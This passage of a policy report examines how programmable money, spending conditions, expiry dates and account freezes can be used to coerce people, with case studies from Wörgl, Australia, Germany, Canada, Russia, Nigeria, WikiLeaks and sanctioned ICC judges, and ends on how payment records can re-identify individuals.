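| Who can block it | The bank | The wallet operator or the PBOC | The Bank of Russia; a commercial bank can close only its own app | The issuer; an exchange, for coins it holds |
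| Who can change the rules | Each bank, within the law | The PBOC for the platform, operators for their own services | The Bank of Russia, by directive | The issuer, within the law and the limits of its contract's code |
| How many must act to shut someone out | Every bank that would serve her | Probably one | One | One, but again for each new address |
| Way into cash | Withdrawal | Through a bank account | Through a bank account | Sale to an exchange or dealer |

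### Does it matter who issues the money?

The design choice that most affects coercion is whether one organisation can act on every account. In ordinary banking, an order has to pass through many institutions, while on the digital ruble platform a few people at the central bank could carry it out. With several independent ledgers, more people would have to go along with coercion, though it would still be possible.

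The next factor is identity. If a ledger names account holders, an official can target a particular person, but if it lists only addresses, he can target the money and must work out who owns it. Cash also matters, because someone who can withdraw her balance quickly can avoid every other control point, provided that shops still take banknotes. Letting one party change the rules alone is also dangerous, particularly when outsiders can't see the change. Tether can block an address at any time, but anyone can look up that it did, whereas the Bank of Russia's ledger is not open to the public in this way.

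Whether the issuer is public or private matters less than any of these. Two private companies froze more than $2.3 billion in an hour. In China, the e-CNY in bank wallets changed from central bank debt to commercial bank debt, but the central platform stayed in place.

Private issuance makes some difference. A central bank that runs the ledger can freeze money on its own decision, but a government that wants Circle to freeze something has to send an order, which Circle can challenge in court. How much this protects users depends on the courts. In a country where judges do what the government wants, a private issuer would have to follow the government's instructions much as a public agency does. Private companies can also freeze money for their own reasons, and a customer who has done nothing illegal may have only the terms of service to rely on.

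## Money with conditions or an expiry date

Attaching a rule to a payment does not necessarily change what the recipient buys. Governments and employers have long put conditions on money, mostly on money for people who had little, so there is some evidence on when such rules matter and when people can ignore them.

### When a condition binds

A condition on money is binding if it changes what a person buys. By economists' standard test, a restricted sum binds only if it exceeds what the person would have spent on the permitted goods anyway.

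Suppose a woman has 1,000 a month and would choose to spend 450 on food and 550 on everything else. The government now pays part of the 1,000 in money she can spend only on food.

- If 300 is food-only, she spends it on food, adds 150 of her ordinary money and has 550 left. She buys exactly what she would have bought before.
- If 800 is food-only, she has 200 for rent, clothes and everything else, which is 350 less than she wanted. She must buy more food than she wanted or leave some of the restricted money unspent.

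The shortfall is R minus what she would have spent on permitted goods, here 800 − 450 = 350. When that figure is zero or negative, the restriction makes no difference.

The test also works for bans. If a card blocks alcohol and gambling but leaves 20% of the money unrestricted, the ban constrains only people who want to spend more than 20% of the money on alcohol and gambling. If the card also blocks cash withdrawals from the other 80%, the ban constrains people who want to spend less than that, because the unrestricted 20% must also cover purchases from sellers who don't take cards. An expiry date constrains only people who would have kept the money past that date.

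Data on American food benefits suggest that people treat restricted money differently from ordinary money even when they don't have to, contrary to what all this assumes.

### Food benefits change more than the test predicts

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives poor households a monthly electronic benefit that they can spend only on groceries. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, studied nearly half a million regular customers of a US grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. They used the chain's records of how each customer paid to work out who was receiving SNAP.

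In the paper's model, a household has y − max(0, f − b) to spend on other goods, where y is its ordinary income, f its spending on eligible food and b its benefit. A household that would choose to spend more than its benefit on eligible food has the same options as if it had received the benefit in cash. Most SNAP households are in this position. By one estimate that the paper cites, 84% spend at least as much on food at home as they get in benefits. Since poor American households spend at most about 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food, the model predicts that they would spend about the same amount of an extra dollar of SNAP on additional food.

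In fact their food spending rose by 50 to 60 cents for each dollar of benefits. Hastings and Shapiro got similar results from households joining SNAP, from households leaving it at the six-month intervals when eligibility often ends, and from changes that Congress made to benefit levels. To see how the same households treated ordinary money, they looked at changes in petrol prices. When prices rose, families spent more on petrol but hardly cut their grocery spending. The gap between benefits and cash appeared even among households that had previously spent more on food than the amount of their benefit.

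The explanation they favour is mental accounting, the habit of assigning money from different sources to different purposes. People interviewed at a food pantry in Rhode Island often said they would use extra benefits differently from extra cash. SNAP recipients also became less careful shoppers, using fewer coupons and buying fewer cheap store brands, but only for goods the benefit covered.

The evidence comes from one chain's regular customers, and some earlier studies found smaller effects. A study of the original food stamp rollout put the figure at 16 to 32 cents and could not rule out that families treated stamps like cash. But research on the extra benefits paid during the pandemic, summarised in Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, again found about 50 cents.

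A label on money can therefore steer people even when the rule doesn't constrain their spending. This effect may improve diets, but it is too weak to make anyone obey an order. In Hastings and Shapiro's fitted model, a household would give up only 0.84% of its monthly consumption to avoid the discomfort of moving its food spending $100 away from its usual level. A family that badly needs money for rent can still free some up by spending less of its own cash on groceries.

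### Gesell's rotting money and the town of Wörgl

Silvio Gesell (1862–1930), a German businessman who lived through a depression in Argentina, thought trade suffered because money, unlike goods, doesn't decay. He wanted money that "rots like potatoes". Each note would lose a thousandth of its face value every week, about 5% a year, and its holder would buy stamps to make up the loss.

The Austrian town of Wörgl tried a stronger version in July 1932. It had about 4,300 inhabitants, 350 of them unemployed, and residents owed it 118,000 schillings in back taxes. *A sustainable miracle?* (Jeremy September, 2026) describes how the mayor, a follower of Gesell, had the town print 32,000 schillings of "labour certificates". Every month the holder of a certificate had to buy a stamp costing 1% of the certificate's value. The local bank would exchange certificates for ordinary schillings for a 2% fee,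 which was cheaper than buying stamps for anyone who wanted to save for more than two months.

The town paid its workers half of their wages in certificates, and later three quarters. The workers had agreed to this beforehand, and shops took the certificates because people could pay taxes with them.

The reported results were impressive. Tax revenue rose by 34%, and the town repaired roads and built a bridge and a ski jump. Unemployment in the town fell by 25% while it rose by 19% across Austria. In *Stamp Scrip*, the American economist Irving Fisher (1933) wrote that such money "now bids fair to sweep this country", but it did not sweep the United States.

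In June 1933 the mayor of Wörgl presented the experiment to 170 other mayors who were interested in copying it. The Austrian central bank invoked its monopoly on issuing money and banned the experiment. The courts upheld the ban, and Wörgl withdrew the notes on 1 September.

It is unclear how much of the recovery the monthly charge caused. Almost all of the first wage payment came back to the town hall as taxes within about a day, and the town could spend the notes again. Alfred Hornung, a contemporary critic, argued that unpaid taxes were perhaps the only thing keeping the notes in circulation. Public works costing about 100,000 schillings would also have created jobs whatever kind of money the workers were paid in. The mayor supplied many of the figures himself, and nobody compared Wörgl with a similar town that had kept ordinary money.

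People also exchanged the certificates for ordinary schillings when they could. Municipal employees took their pay straight downstairs to the bank and accepted the 2% loss. By one account, people redeemed 34,500 schillings' worth in nine months, but the fee income reported elsewhere implies 66,300. September could not reconcile the figures because the daily exchange records no longer exist. The town had set aside only 12,000 schillings to back the notes. Although the money was designed to stop hoarding, collectors kept some of it, and CoinsWeekly's *The Year of the Freigeld in Wörgl* puts their share at a third by late summer 1933.

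### China's expiring e-CNY

China's trials of expiring digital money used gifts instead of wages. In October 2020 the city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan (about $30) each in e-CNY. They had just under a week to spend it at some 3,400 shops in one district, and they could not send it to anyone else or move it to a bank account. The city took back whatever was left. The 47,573 people who claimed their gift received about 9.5 million yuan in total and spent about 8.8 million of it. Suzhou held a similar lottery for 100,000 people that December.

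The trial showed that an expiry date on e-CNY works, but it provided little evidence of whether the date changed anyone's shopping. Most people spend 200 yuan within a week anyway, and they could spend the expiring money and save 200 yuan of their own instead. But an expiry date on a month's salary would make it impossible to save in that form of money, and a person with no savings has less to live on if she loses her job or refuses an order.

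### Company scrip and the laws against it

Employers put conditions on wages long before they had software to do it. In isolated American mining and timber towns around 1900, many companies issued paper or metal tokens, called scrip, that the company store accepted at face value. Other shops took scrip at a discount or refused it.

The economic historian Price Fishback, who studied coal towns of the early 1900s, found that miners were less trapped by debt and high prices than is usually thought. Scrip was mostly an advance on wages before payday, miners received a good part of their earnings in cash, and mines that competed for workers could not raise store prices freely. This competition protected workers from coercion because they could leave for another mine. Where one company was the only employer, the landlord and the shopkeeper, a worker who quarrelled with it could lose his pay, his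 home and his credit at once.

Lawmakers restricted paying workers in scrip or goods before economists had settled how harmful the practice was. Britain's Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay wages in coin, and an 1887 Act extended the rule to nearly all manual workers. US federal wage rules don't count scrip toward the minimum wage. In 2008 Mexico's Supreme Court ruled against Walmart's Mexican subsidiary, which had paid part of its workers' wages in vouchers for its own shops.

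### Australia's cashless debit card

No similar rule protects welfare payments in Australia. The federal government began restricting how they could be spent in the Northern Territory in 2007, as part of an intervention in Aboriginal communities. The restrictions have generally covered 50% to 90% of a person's payments, according to *Compulsory Income Management in the NT* (2025), a briefing by the Northern Territory Council of Social Service (NTCOSS).

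The government introduced the cashless debit card in 2016, first in Ceduna in South Australia and then in the East Kimberley region of Western Australia. It put 80% of a person's benefits on the card and 20% in their ordinary bank account. People could use the card to pay for groceries, rent and bills, but not for alcohol, gambling or gift cards that work like cash, and they could not withdraw cash with it.

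A University of Adelaide evaluation (2021) collected 1,963 valid survey responses and several hundred interviews in three regions. Depending on the definition, 10 to 20% of respondents had a drinking problem. About 6% used illegal drugs, and around 15% had gambled before the card arrived. For most people on the card, the ban on alcohol and gambling probably didn't constrain them. The limit on cash did affect many of them, and people who felt they needed the card least were among those who reported costly obstacles to managing their money.

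Drinking fell in the trial areas, but the evaluators could not separate the card's effect from that of other policies, such as local alcohol restrictions. They saw signs of less gambling in the short term and reached no firm conclusion on drugs. A majority of respondents reported shame, discrimination or unfairness. Participants were split about evenly on personal control, with Indigenous participants more likely to report an improvement. The card seemed to help some of the most vulnerable people with their finances, but most participants still wanted to get off it. A separate 2020 study by the University of South Australia and Monash University found only a "nominal impact" on the behaviour the card was meant to change.

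The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation and performance of the cashless debit card trial* concluded that the Department of Social Services had not shown that the card met its aims. The law required an independent expert to review the Adelaide evaluation, but none did. Putting conditions on money was also still expensive. The programme cost A$36.5 million in 2020–21, or roughly A$2,200 for each of the 16,685 people on it in February 2022.

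#### The end of the card and what replaced it

Parliament abolished the card in September 2022, as Labor had promised. People in four regions could leave or volunteer for its successor, enhanced income management, but those in the Northern Territory, Cape York and Doomadgee had to move to it. The Australian National Audit Office found that only 181 people volunteered. About 12,600 others left and stopped having their payments managed.

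That looks like a clear verdict from the people concerned, but Moskos, Isherwood and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Impact of the Cessation of the Cashless Debit Card*, heard that poor information, a complicated process and family pressure had discouraged people from staying on the card. The 290 people they interviewed widely agreed that the end of the card had reduced stigma and given people more control. Many in three of the four regions also reported more drinking and worse care of children. Police data from Western Australia showed little substantial change, and the researchers say none of their evidence can establish cause.

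The successor uses the same technology and also includes product-level blocking. The till blocks card payments for banned items, so a shopper can use the card to buy bread but not beer in the same visit.

Compulsory income management continues in Australia despite a promise to end it. The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues raised* records that in 2024 the department told a committee it would phase out compulsory schemes in favour of voluntary ones. In June 2026 the government instead removed the dates on which parts of the compulsory schemes would have lapsed. Markham and Klein (2026) argue in *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022* that Parliament now won't have to return to the question until 2033. The two academics oppose the policy and cite research linking its introduction to lower birth weights.

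The Department of Social Services' *Income Management (IM) and enhanced IM* (2026) counted 33,069 people under the two remaining schemes on 3 July 2026, including 30,757 in the Northern Territory. The *Income management data summary* (2026) shows that in March about 8% were volunteers, while about 85% were included because they were young and not in work or study, or had been on benefits for a long time. Officials had not looked at how these people spent their money before restricting it. About four in five were Indigenous.

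### Payment cards for asylum seekers

Germany's federal and state governments agreed in November 2023 to put asylum seekers' benefits on a payment card, and a federal law followed in May 2024. Most states capped cash at €50 a month per adult. A single adult receiving the full benefit of €441 a month in 2025 therefore had to spend nearly nine tenths of it by card. The card also blocks transfers abroad, and authorities can limit where it works.

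One aim of the card was to stop asylum seekers from sending benefits to relatives or smugglers. That restriction probably makes no difference to most of them, since the research institute DIW found that only about 7% of refugees in Germany sent money abroad in 2021. The cash limit affects far more people, because second-hand sellers, market stalls and many small shops require cash. In several cities, volunteers responded by letting asylum seekers buy supermarket vouchers with the card and exchange them for their full value in cash.

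Britain's ASPEN card gives people more freedom to spend, but it shows how much officials can do by monitoring its use. Most asylum seekers with the card can withdraw cash, although people whose claims have failed and who receive a different kind of support can only pay by card. In 2024 the standard payment for someone who had to buy their own food was £49.18 a week. The Home Office, which runs the asylum system, can see where and when people use the card. The campaign group Privacy International has reported cases in which officials used these records to check whether people were living in their assigned housing. Those who appeared to be elsewhere risked losing their support. In 2025 the Home Office began looking into gambling by cardholders after PoliticsHome published figures from card records.

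A card holder who knows this has a reason not to visit a friend in another town, even though no rule on the card prevents her from buying lunch there. Monitoring payments can therefore restrict a person's movement without blocking any of them, if she depends on the money and believes that someone will check her payments.

### State digital currencies with a purpose

Some central banks have tried similar conditions on CBDCs. In 2024 the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, Shaktikanta Das, described using the digital rupee for loans to tenant farmers. They own no land that a bank could take as security, so the bank limits the loan to seeds, fertiliser and other farm supplies. This restricts a farmer who would have spent part of the money on something else, but he accepts the limit in exchange for a loan he might not otherwise get.

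Kazakhstan's central bank began in 2023 by paying for free school meals in Almaty with digital tenge that could be spent on nothing else. It later marked digital tenge for the construction of a railway so that the government could track public money from one contractor to the next. The trials tested whether the technology worked and offer little evidence on whether the conditions changed what people bought or reduced theft.

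Both countries use what Singapore's central bank calls purpose-bound money, or something close to it. A railway contractor whose budget is marked for certain uses is in a much stronger position than an unemployed person whose income is, because the contractor can decline the contract and can spend his own household money as he likes.

### How people get round conditions

The most common way around a spending rule is to buy permitted goods for a friend in return for cash, which takes no technical skill. The University of Adelaide lists workarounds among the problems that people reported with the Australian card. If the friend demands a discount, the restriction works like a tax on the buyer's income, because she can still buy what she likes but has less to spend. The loss was 2% in Wörgl, and there was none in German cities where volunteers made the exchange.

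Such exchanges only work if some people still have unrestricted money. When a scheme covers 30,000 welfare recipients, their neighbours, relatives and shopkeepers still have ordinary dollars. If everyone's money carried the same rule, there would be nobody to swap with, and people would have to barter or use foreign money. A universal scheme would therefore be harder to escape than experience with small ones suggests.

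### Whether conditions spread to wages

Restrictions on benefits have spread to more people and lasted longer than governments first said they would. A 2015 Australian law allowed a trial of a benefits card in up to three areas, with up to 10,000 people, until June 2018. In 2018 Parliament removed the limit on areas and raised the cap to 15,000 people, and in 2020 it made the trial a continuing programme.

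The reasons for restricting someone's money have widened too. In October 2025 the Northern Territory government announced that it would refer parents on income support to income management if their children missed school. The education minister, quoted in *NT government to refer parents of truant children to income management* (Brennan, 2025), presented this as help for families. But truancy has nothing to do with what the parents buy, so the restriction works as a penalty, and a government could attach the same penalty to other conduct.

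None of these welfare and asylum schemes has spread to wages. Wörgl and the company towns began with wages, and both depended on an employer who also controlled a place where workers could spend them. The Russian finance ministry's salaries in digital rubles are voluntary and have no known spending rules. Governments have found it much easier to restrict money they can describe as a gift from taxpayers, especially when the recipients are few, poor or unable to vote.

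### How much restricted income is enough to coerce

No single percentage separates a harmless condition from a coercive one. The binding test shows when a rule changes what somebody buys today, but someone can gain power over a person before that happens. In the first example, the 300 in food-only money did not change what the woman bought. But if she needs 900 a month to live, she cannot manage on the other 700, so whoever can shorten the list of approved shops or withhold the 300 can threaten her with hunger or eviction.

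This gives a second threshold. If a person has income T and needs N for necessities, whoever controls the restricted part, R, has a serious hold over her once R exceeds T − N.

| Monthly income (T) | Necessities (N) | Restricted sum above which she depends on the controller | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 70% |

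Savings, help from relatives and a court that can restore her money quickly all raise the threshold. The controller also has a hold over her only if it can tighten the rule or stop the money at will. Still, the pattern explains why the Australian and German schemes are serious for the people in them. Services Australia's *Youth and long-term payment recipients* gives the current restricted share for those groups as 50%, and very few people on benefits could live on the other half.

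Stopping one cheap purchase requires restricting a much larger share of a person's income. If a government critic has 1,000 a month, of which 800 can be spent only on food, she can still pay 40 for a train to a march. To stop her through spending rules alone, the official would have to leave less than 40 (4% of her income) unrestricted and make sure nobody lent her the fare. Threatening her whole income would be easier than controlling each purchase.

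A government would need to control wages to have the same hold over most employed people. The old laws against scrip offer some protection, but they were written to stop employers from paying in something other than the national currency, so they might not help if the government put conditions on the national currency itself.

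## Cutting people off from their money

Governments and companies have already cut people off from their whole income through ordinary bank accounts and cards, without programmable money. Financial exclusion usually means that poor people can't get a bank account. It becomes coercion when someone blocks a person or organisation from paying or being paid, in order to punish them or change what they or other people do.

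What such a block must achieve depends on the aim of whoever orders it. To punish, it only has to hurt the target. Deterrence works only if other people hear about the block. Cutting off an organisation's donations may be enough to stop it from working, even if it keeps the money it already has. Forcing a concession is harder, because the target must believe that she will get her money back if, and only if, she gives in.

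### Canada's emergency order

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters with large trucks blocked the streets around Canada's Parliament, and others blocked border crossings. Many opposed COVID-19 restrictions. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988. This gave the government temporary powers, including the power to direct banks to freeze assets (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

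The economic order came into force the next day. Banks, insurers and other financial firms had to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the banned protests, directly or indirectly, and to keep checking whether they had such customers. They didn't need a court's approval, and nobody could sue them for complying in good faith. The federal police, the RCMP, sent them the names of prominent protesters and of people who refused to move their vehicles. The RCMP said it never sent them a list of donors. The Canadian Bankers Association later told MPs that banks had also frozen a small number of accounts after their own reviews.

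The official inquiry found that banks had frozen about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Banks began to release the accounts around 21 February, after police had cleared Ottawa, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February. Most people therefore got their money back within about a week. The order gave account holders no procedure for challenging a freeze, and a freeze on a joint account also blocked the other holder's access.

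The freezes were meant to end the blockades and discourage people from joining or supporting them. The blockades ended, but little of that can be credited to the freezes. Police had reopened the bridge at Windsor, the busiest of the blocked crossings, before the order existed, and they cleared Ottawa with arrests and tow trucks. Some truckers may have left because they feared for their accounts, though it is hard to know how many.

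The government called its measures targeted, proportional and time-limited. The inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the Act. The courts have so far disagreed. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that there had been no national emergency, and in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), the appeal court also found that the rules on freezing accounts and sharing information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The government won on some constitutional points, according to its law firm, McCarthy Tétrault (2026).

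The government now accuses those courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", The Canadian Press reports in *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* that police could have removed the blockades under existing laws. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The freeze lasted about a week, and the first ruling came almost two years later. The courts may restrain the next government that considers such an order, but they did not help the account holders while their money was frozen.

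### Russia's list of "terrorists and extremists"

In Russia, account freezes last for years. Rosfinmonitoring, the financial intelligence agency, keeps a public list of "terrorists and extremists" whose money banks must freeze. The Insider's *Banking on repression* traces the list to a 2001 law against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The list had about 1,500 names when a newspaper published its open section in 2011. It later included suspects who had not yet stood trial. Since June 2025 it has also covered people charged with spreading "fake news" about the army or "discrediting" it.

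By 10 November 2026 the list included more than 23,500 people, about one Russian in 6,000, according to Версия-Саратов's *Число людей, признанных в России террористами и экстремистами, превысило 23,5 тысячи*. Rosfinmonitoring added 38 people that day and removed six. The Moscow Times' *Russia Adds Record Number of Minors to ‘Terrorist and Extremist’ Register* (2025) reports that the agency listed 341 minors in 2025 and later removed one.

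#### What a listed person may spend

The Bank of Russia's *Вопросы к Федеральному закону № 115-ФЗ в редакции Федерального закона № 462-ФЗ*, a set of answers to banks' questions, explains the current rules for listed people. A listed person can receive any amount of wages in her account, but a government decree caps how much of them she can spend. She may also receive and spend a pension or benefits and pay her taxes and fines. If she wants to spend more than the cap or repay an old debt, the bank must first suspend the payment, and the authorities can stop it.

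An opposition blogger whom The Insider calls Vladimir served a prison sentence for "public calls" in support of extremism and terrorism. After his release, a bank told him that he could have an account without a card and withdraw up to 22,440 rubles ($284) a month, the minimum wage at the time. His room cost 16,000 rubles a month. The minimum wage rose to 27,093 rubles in January 2026, so the limit may have risen too. Vladimir looked for work as a porter and a security guard, but employers wanted to pay wages to a card in his own name, and no bank would issue one. He expects to stay on the list for eight more years.

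From 9 February 2027, stricter rules will require a listed person to ask Rosfinmonitoring to approve the account she uses, and the agency will have ten working days to decide. Without its approval, the bank must refuse even incoming wages. If the police put a listed person on a wanted list, banks must suspend permitted payments too, according to *On improving the system for freezing assets of persons linked to terrorism* (2026) by the Eurasian Group, the regional body against money laundering.

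The sums frozen are small. ПРАЙМ's *Замороженные активы экстремистов в 2025 году превысили полмиллиарда рублей* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at just over half a billion rubles. Newslab.ru's *В России более 4 тыс. человек попали в список причастных к экстремизму* reports that 4,011 people were added to the list that year. Even if all the money had belonged to them, it would come to only about 125,000 rubles ($1,600) each. The list harms people mainly by making ordinary work and housing so hard to get.

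#### The unpublished list and the exiles

A commission of several state agencies can also freeze accounts on suspicion, without a court ruling or a criminal case. Banks receive its decisions on a separate, unpublished list. Meduza's *Human rights lawyers obtain a secret Russian registry* (2026) reports that the human rights group Department One obtained this list and found more than 3,000 people on it, including well-known journalists and musicians.

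Meduza's *Russia begins widespread freezing of bank accounts belonging to exiled cultural figures* (2026) reports that one of them discovered the freeze "completely by accident". About 100 of those affected had links to SlovoNovo, a festival of Russian culture, but its founder, Marat Gelman, said the freeze was a real problem only for the 15 to 20 who still had assets in Russia. A secret freeze is also a poor deterrent until people hear about it.

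Two laws passed in 2026 are more openly meant to force concessions. One lets the state seize the accounts of Russians abroad who have committed certain political offences, such as insulting officials, and keep the accounts frozen until the owners pay the fine. The other requires banks to block transfers and access to online banking for people whom Russia prosecutes in their absence, according to the Journal of Democracy. Meduza's *Putin signs law restricting the rights of Kremlin critics living abroad* (2026) quotes the speaker of the lower house, Vyacheslav Volodin, as saying that those who had left "need to think about how they will turn themselves in". It is too early to know whether the laws will make anyone go back.

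The Bank of Russia defends the stricter rules on listed people by saying that they improve the freezing of terrorist money and meet international standards. Larisa Romanova, a lawyer who was on the list, replies that those standards call for individual restrictions that a judge can review. She says the law has never had an appeals procedure, but T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 35* says that people on the public list can appeal. If they can, few appear to succeed, judging by the removal figures.

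Campaigning did get the restrictions eased once. A new rule in 2013 cut listed people off from all income, including pensions. After petitions and a meeting with a prominent member of parliament, the authorities let them spend 10,000 rubles a month, plus the same amount for each dependent relative.

### Nigeria's protest organisers

In October 2020, young Nigerians demonstrated against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a police unit known for torture and extortion. Gatefield, a company supporting journalists who covered the protests, said its bank blocked its account mid-month. Some organisers also could not use their money.

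On 4 November, the Federal High Court in Abuja allowed Nigeria's central bank to freeze the accounts of 19 people and Gatefield for 90 days while it investigated. The judge heard only the central bank's side, which was that the money might be linked to terrorism. Gatefield's bank had frozen its account almost three weeks earlier, so in at least that case the order gave legal backing to a freeze already in place.

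The account holders hired lawyers and contested the freeze. On 10 February 2021 the same judge released the accounts after the two sides agreed to end the case. By then Gatefield had been without its money for nearly four months, and no court had found that any of the 20 account holders had financed terrorism.

The central bank's application came too late to stop the demonstrations, which had largely ended after soldiers fired on protesters at a toll gate in Lagos on 20 October, two weeks before the order. The freeze is easier to understand as a punishment for the organisers and a warning to anyone planning another protest.

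### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing some 250,000 US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within about ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it, and Bank of America followed later in December. No court had ordered the companies to do this. US senator Joe Lieberman had publicly urged companies to cut ties with WikiLeaks, but he had no power to compel them. In January 2011, the US Treasury said it did not have enough evidence to put the organisation on a sanctions list.

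The companies relied on their own terms of service. PayPal pointed to its ban on customers who encourage illegal activity and to a State Department letter that described the publication as illegal. The department had sent that letter to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal. A company may have good reasons not to do business with a publisher of stolen documents, but a publisher refused by both Visa and Mastercard can't simply switch to a competitor.

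WikiLeaks said the blockade destroyed 95% of its revenue. In October 2011 it suspended publishing to focus on raising money. By then it had released all the cables, so the blockade damaged the organisation without keeping the documents secret.

DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, the Icelandic company that processed Visa payments. A Reykjavik court ruled in 2012 that Valitor had broken its contract and had to reopen the service or pay a daily fine. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in April 2013, almost two and a half years after the blockade began.

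### US sanctions on judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order allowing sanctions on ICC officials, and by the end of the year his administration had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors. It argued that the court had no authority over citizens of the United States or Israel, neither of which has accepted its jurisdiction, and that investigating them threatened American sovereignty.

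US sanctions law forbids American companies and individuals to provide a sanctioned person with money, goods or services. It can affect a judge in the Netherlands because many of the companies she uses every day are American, including the networks behind most European payment cards.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who had helped issue the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, described the effects of the sanctions to *Le Monde* in November 2025. Companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. He said some banks outside the United States had also closed sanctioned people's accounts, although American law didn't apply to those banks directly. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had disappeared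 from her device.

Sanctioned people can ask the US Treasury to remove them from its list, but that means appealing to the government that put them there. Guillou called on the European Union to use its blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies from obeying another country's sanctions.

The sanctions made the judges' lives harder, but in 2025 they did not get Washington what it wanted. In December the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli attempt to halt the investigation into the war in Gaza. Three days later the United States sanctioned two of the judges who had voted with the majority.

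### Almost nobody refused

| Case | Who decided | Who carried it out | Refusals on record | How long it lasted | Redress | Was the aim achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal cabinet | Banks, mostly from police names | None by a bank | About a week | Court rulings from 2024; Supreme Court appeal pending | The blockades ended, mainly through police action |
| Russia | Investigators, Rosfinmonitoring and a commission | Banks, within 24 hours | One insurance agent, who backed down | Years | Very little | As punishment, yes; too early to tell whether exiles will return |
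| Nigeria | The central bank, then a court | Commercial banks | None by a bank | Three to four months | Release after a settlement | Too late to end the protests |
| WikiLeaks | Payment companies | The same companies | A few smaller payment firms kept working with it | More than two years | A contract case in Iceland | Income fell, but publication went on |
| ICC judges | The US government | Card networks, online services and some banks | None by a large US company | Since 2025 | A request to the US Treasury | Not by the end of 2025 |

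No bank in these cases is known to have openly refused an order from its own government. Some may have quietly delayed a freeze or overlooked a customer, which would leave little public trace, but the objections on record are modest. When Russia cut the time for freezing an account from one working day to 24 hours, banks asked the authorities to publish new names during office hours. The authorities replied that the rule allowed no exceptions.

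One Russian insurance agent did try to help a man whom The Insider calls Kirill. He could not find a company that would insure his car because he was on the list, but she entered his details by hand and issued the policy. The next day she rang in a panic and asked him to cancel it, because somebody had threatened to take away her licence and her job. Kirill later moved to Armenia, where a small bank branch let him sign the papers for an account. Head office told the branch to close the account the following day.

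Many firms went further than they had to. Canadian banks froze accounts that the police had not named, and some banks outside the United States dropped customers who were under American sanctions. This is unsurprising, because a bank that ignores an order risks fines or the loss of its licence, while one that cuts off a harmless customer usually loses only that customer. In Canada, the government had also protected banks that acted in good faith from lawsuits.

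The effective resistance came from judges and banks that did not have to obey. Judges in Canada and Iceland ruled against the measures, but only after long delays. Banks in the European Union generally don't treat the Russian list as a reason to close an account. Denis Kozak, a Russian anarchist on the list, opened an account at a German savings bank, which asked him no questions.

In these cases, clerks hardly ever refused to freeze accounts, so automation would have made the freezes faster and cheaper without removing much resistance. This weakens one part of the fear described at the start, that AI would replace clerks who might refuse.

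These groups were small, though. Nigeria's order covered 20 account holders, Canada's covered about 280 accounts, and even the Russian list covers less than 0.1% of the population. It is unknown whether bank staff would also obey an order against a tenth of the population, including their own relatives, but a government that could automate the whole process would not need their cooperation.

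## What AI can read from payment records and how often it errs

In most of the freezes described above, the authorities already had a list of names. A government that wanted to coerce a much larger group would first have to identify its members, and payment records are an obvious place to look. AI makes the search easier, but it often picks out the wrong people.

### What a payment record contains

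Each card payment produces 10 to 20 basic data fields, according to *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper by Visa's research division. They include the time, the amount, the shop, the type of business and its location, but not the goods bought.

A bank transfer also shows which way the money went. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) gives the example of a music school. A customer who pays the school is probably a pupil or a parent, while one who receives money from it is probably a teacher.

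A repressive government could learn without AI some of the facts it would most want. If it has the account number of an opposition party, an ordinary database search will list everyone who has sent the party money. AI is useful for finding people who have left no such obvious trace.

### Four purchases identify most people

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in one developed country. The records listed the shop, day and price of each payment and identified each person by a code instead of a name or account number.

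The researchers asked how many of a person's purchases an outsider would have to know to find that person in the data. Their example is Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one code has payments in both places on those days, it must be Scott's, and the outsider can read all his other purchases. When the researchers tested this with randomly chosen purchases, four were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the rough price of each purchase raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

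Blurring the data gave little protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and put prices into broad bands. Four purchases then identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%.

Matching a person's known purchases to payment records is useful mainly for identifying people on ledgers that list only codes or addresses, such as those of stablecoins, because banks already know their customers' names. An official who had seen a critic pay in two cafés could look for the one address that made both payments, unless she used a new address each time or the system hid payments cryptographically. But someone has to observe the purchases first, which is easy for one critic but hard for a million people unless another source, such as phone location data, shows where and when they shopped.

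### Guessing what kind of person someone is

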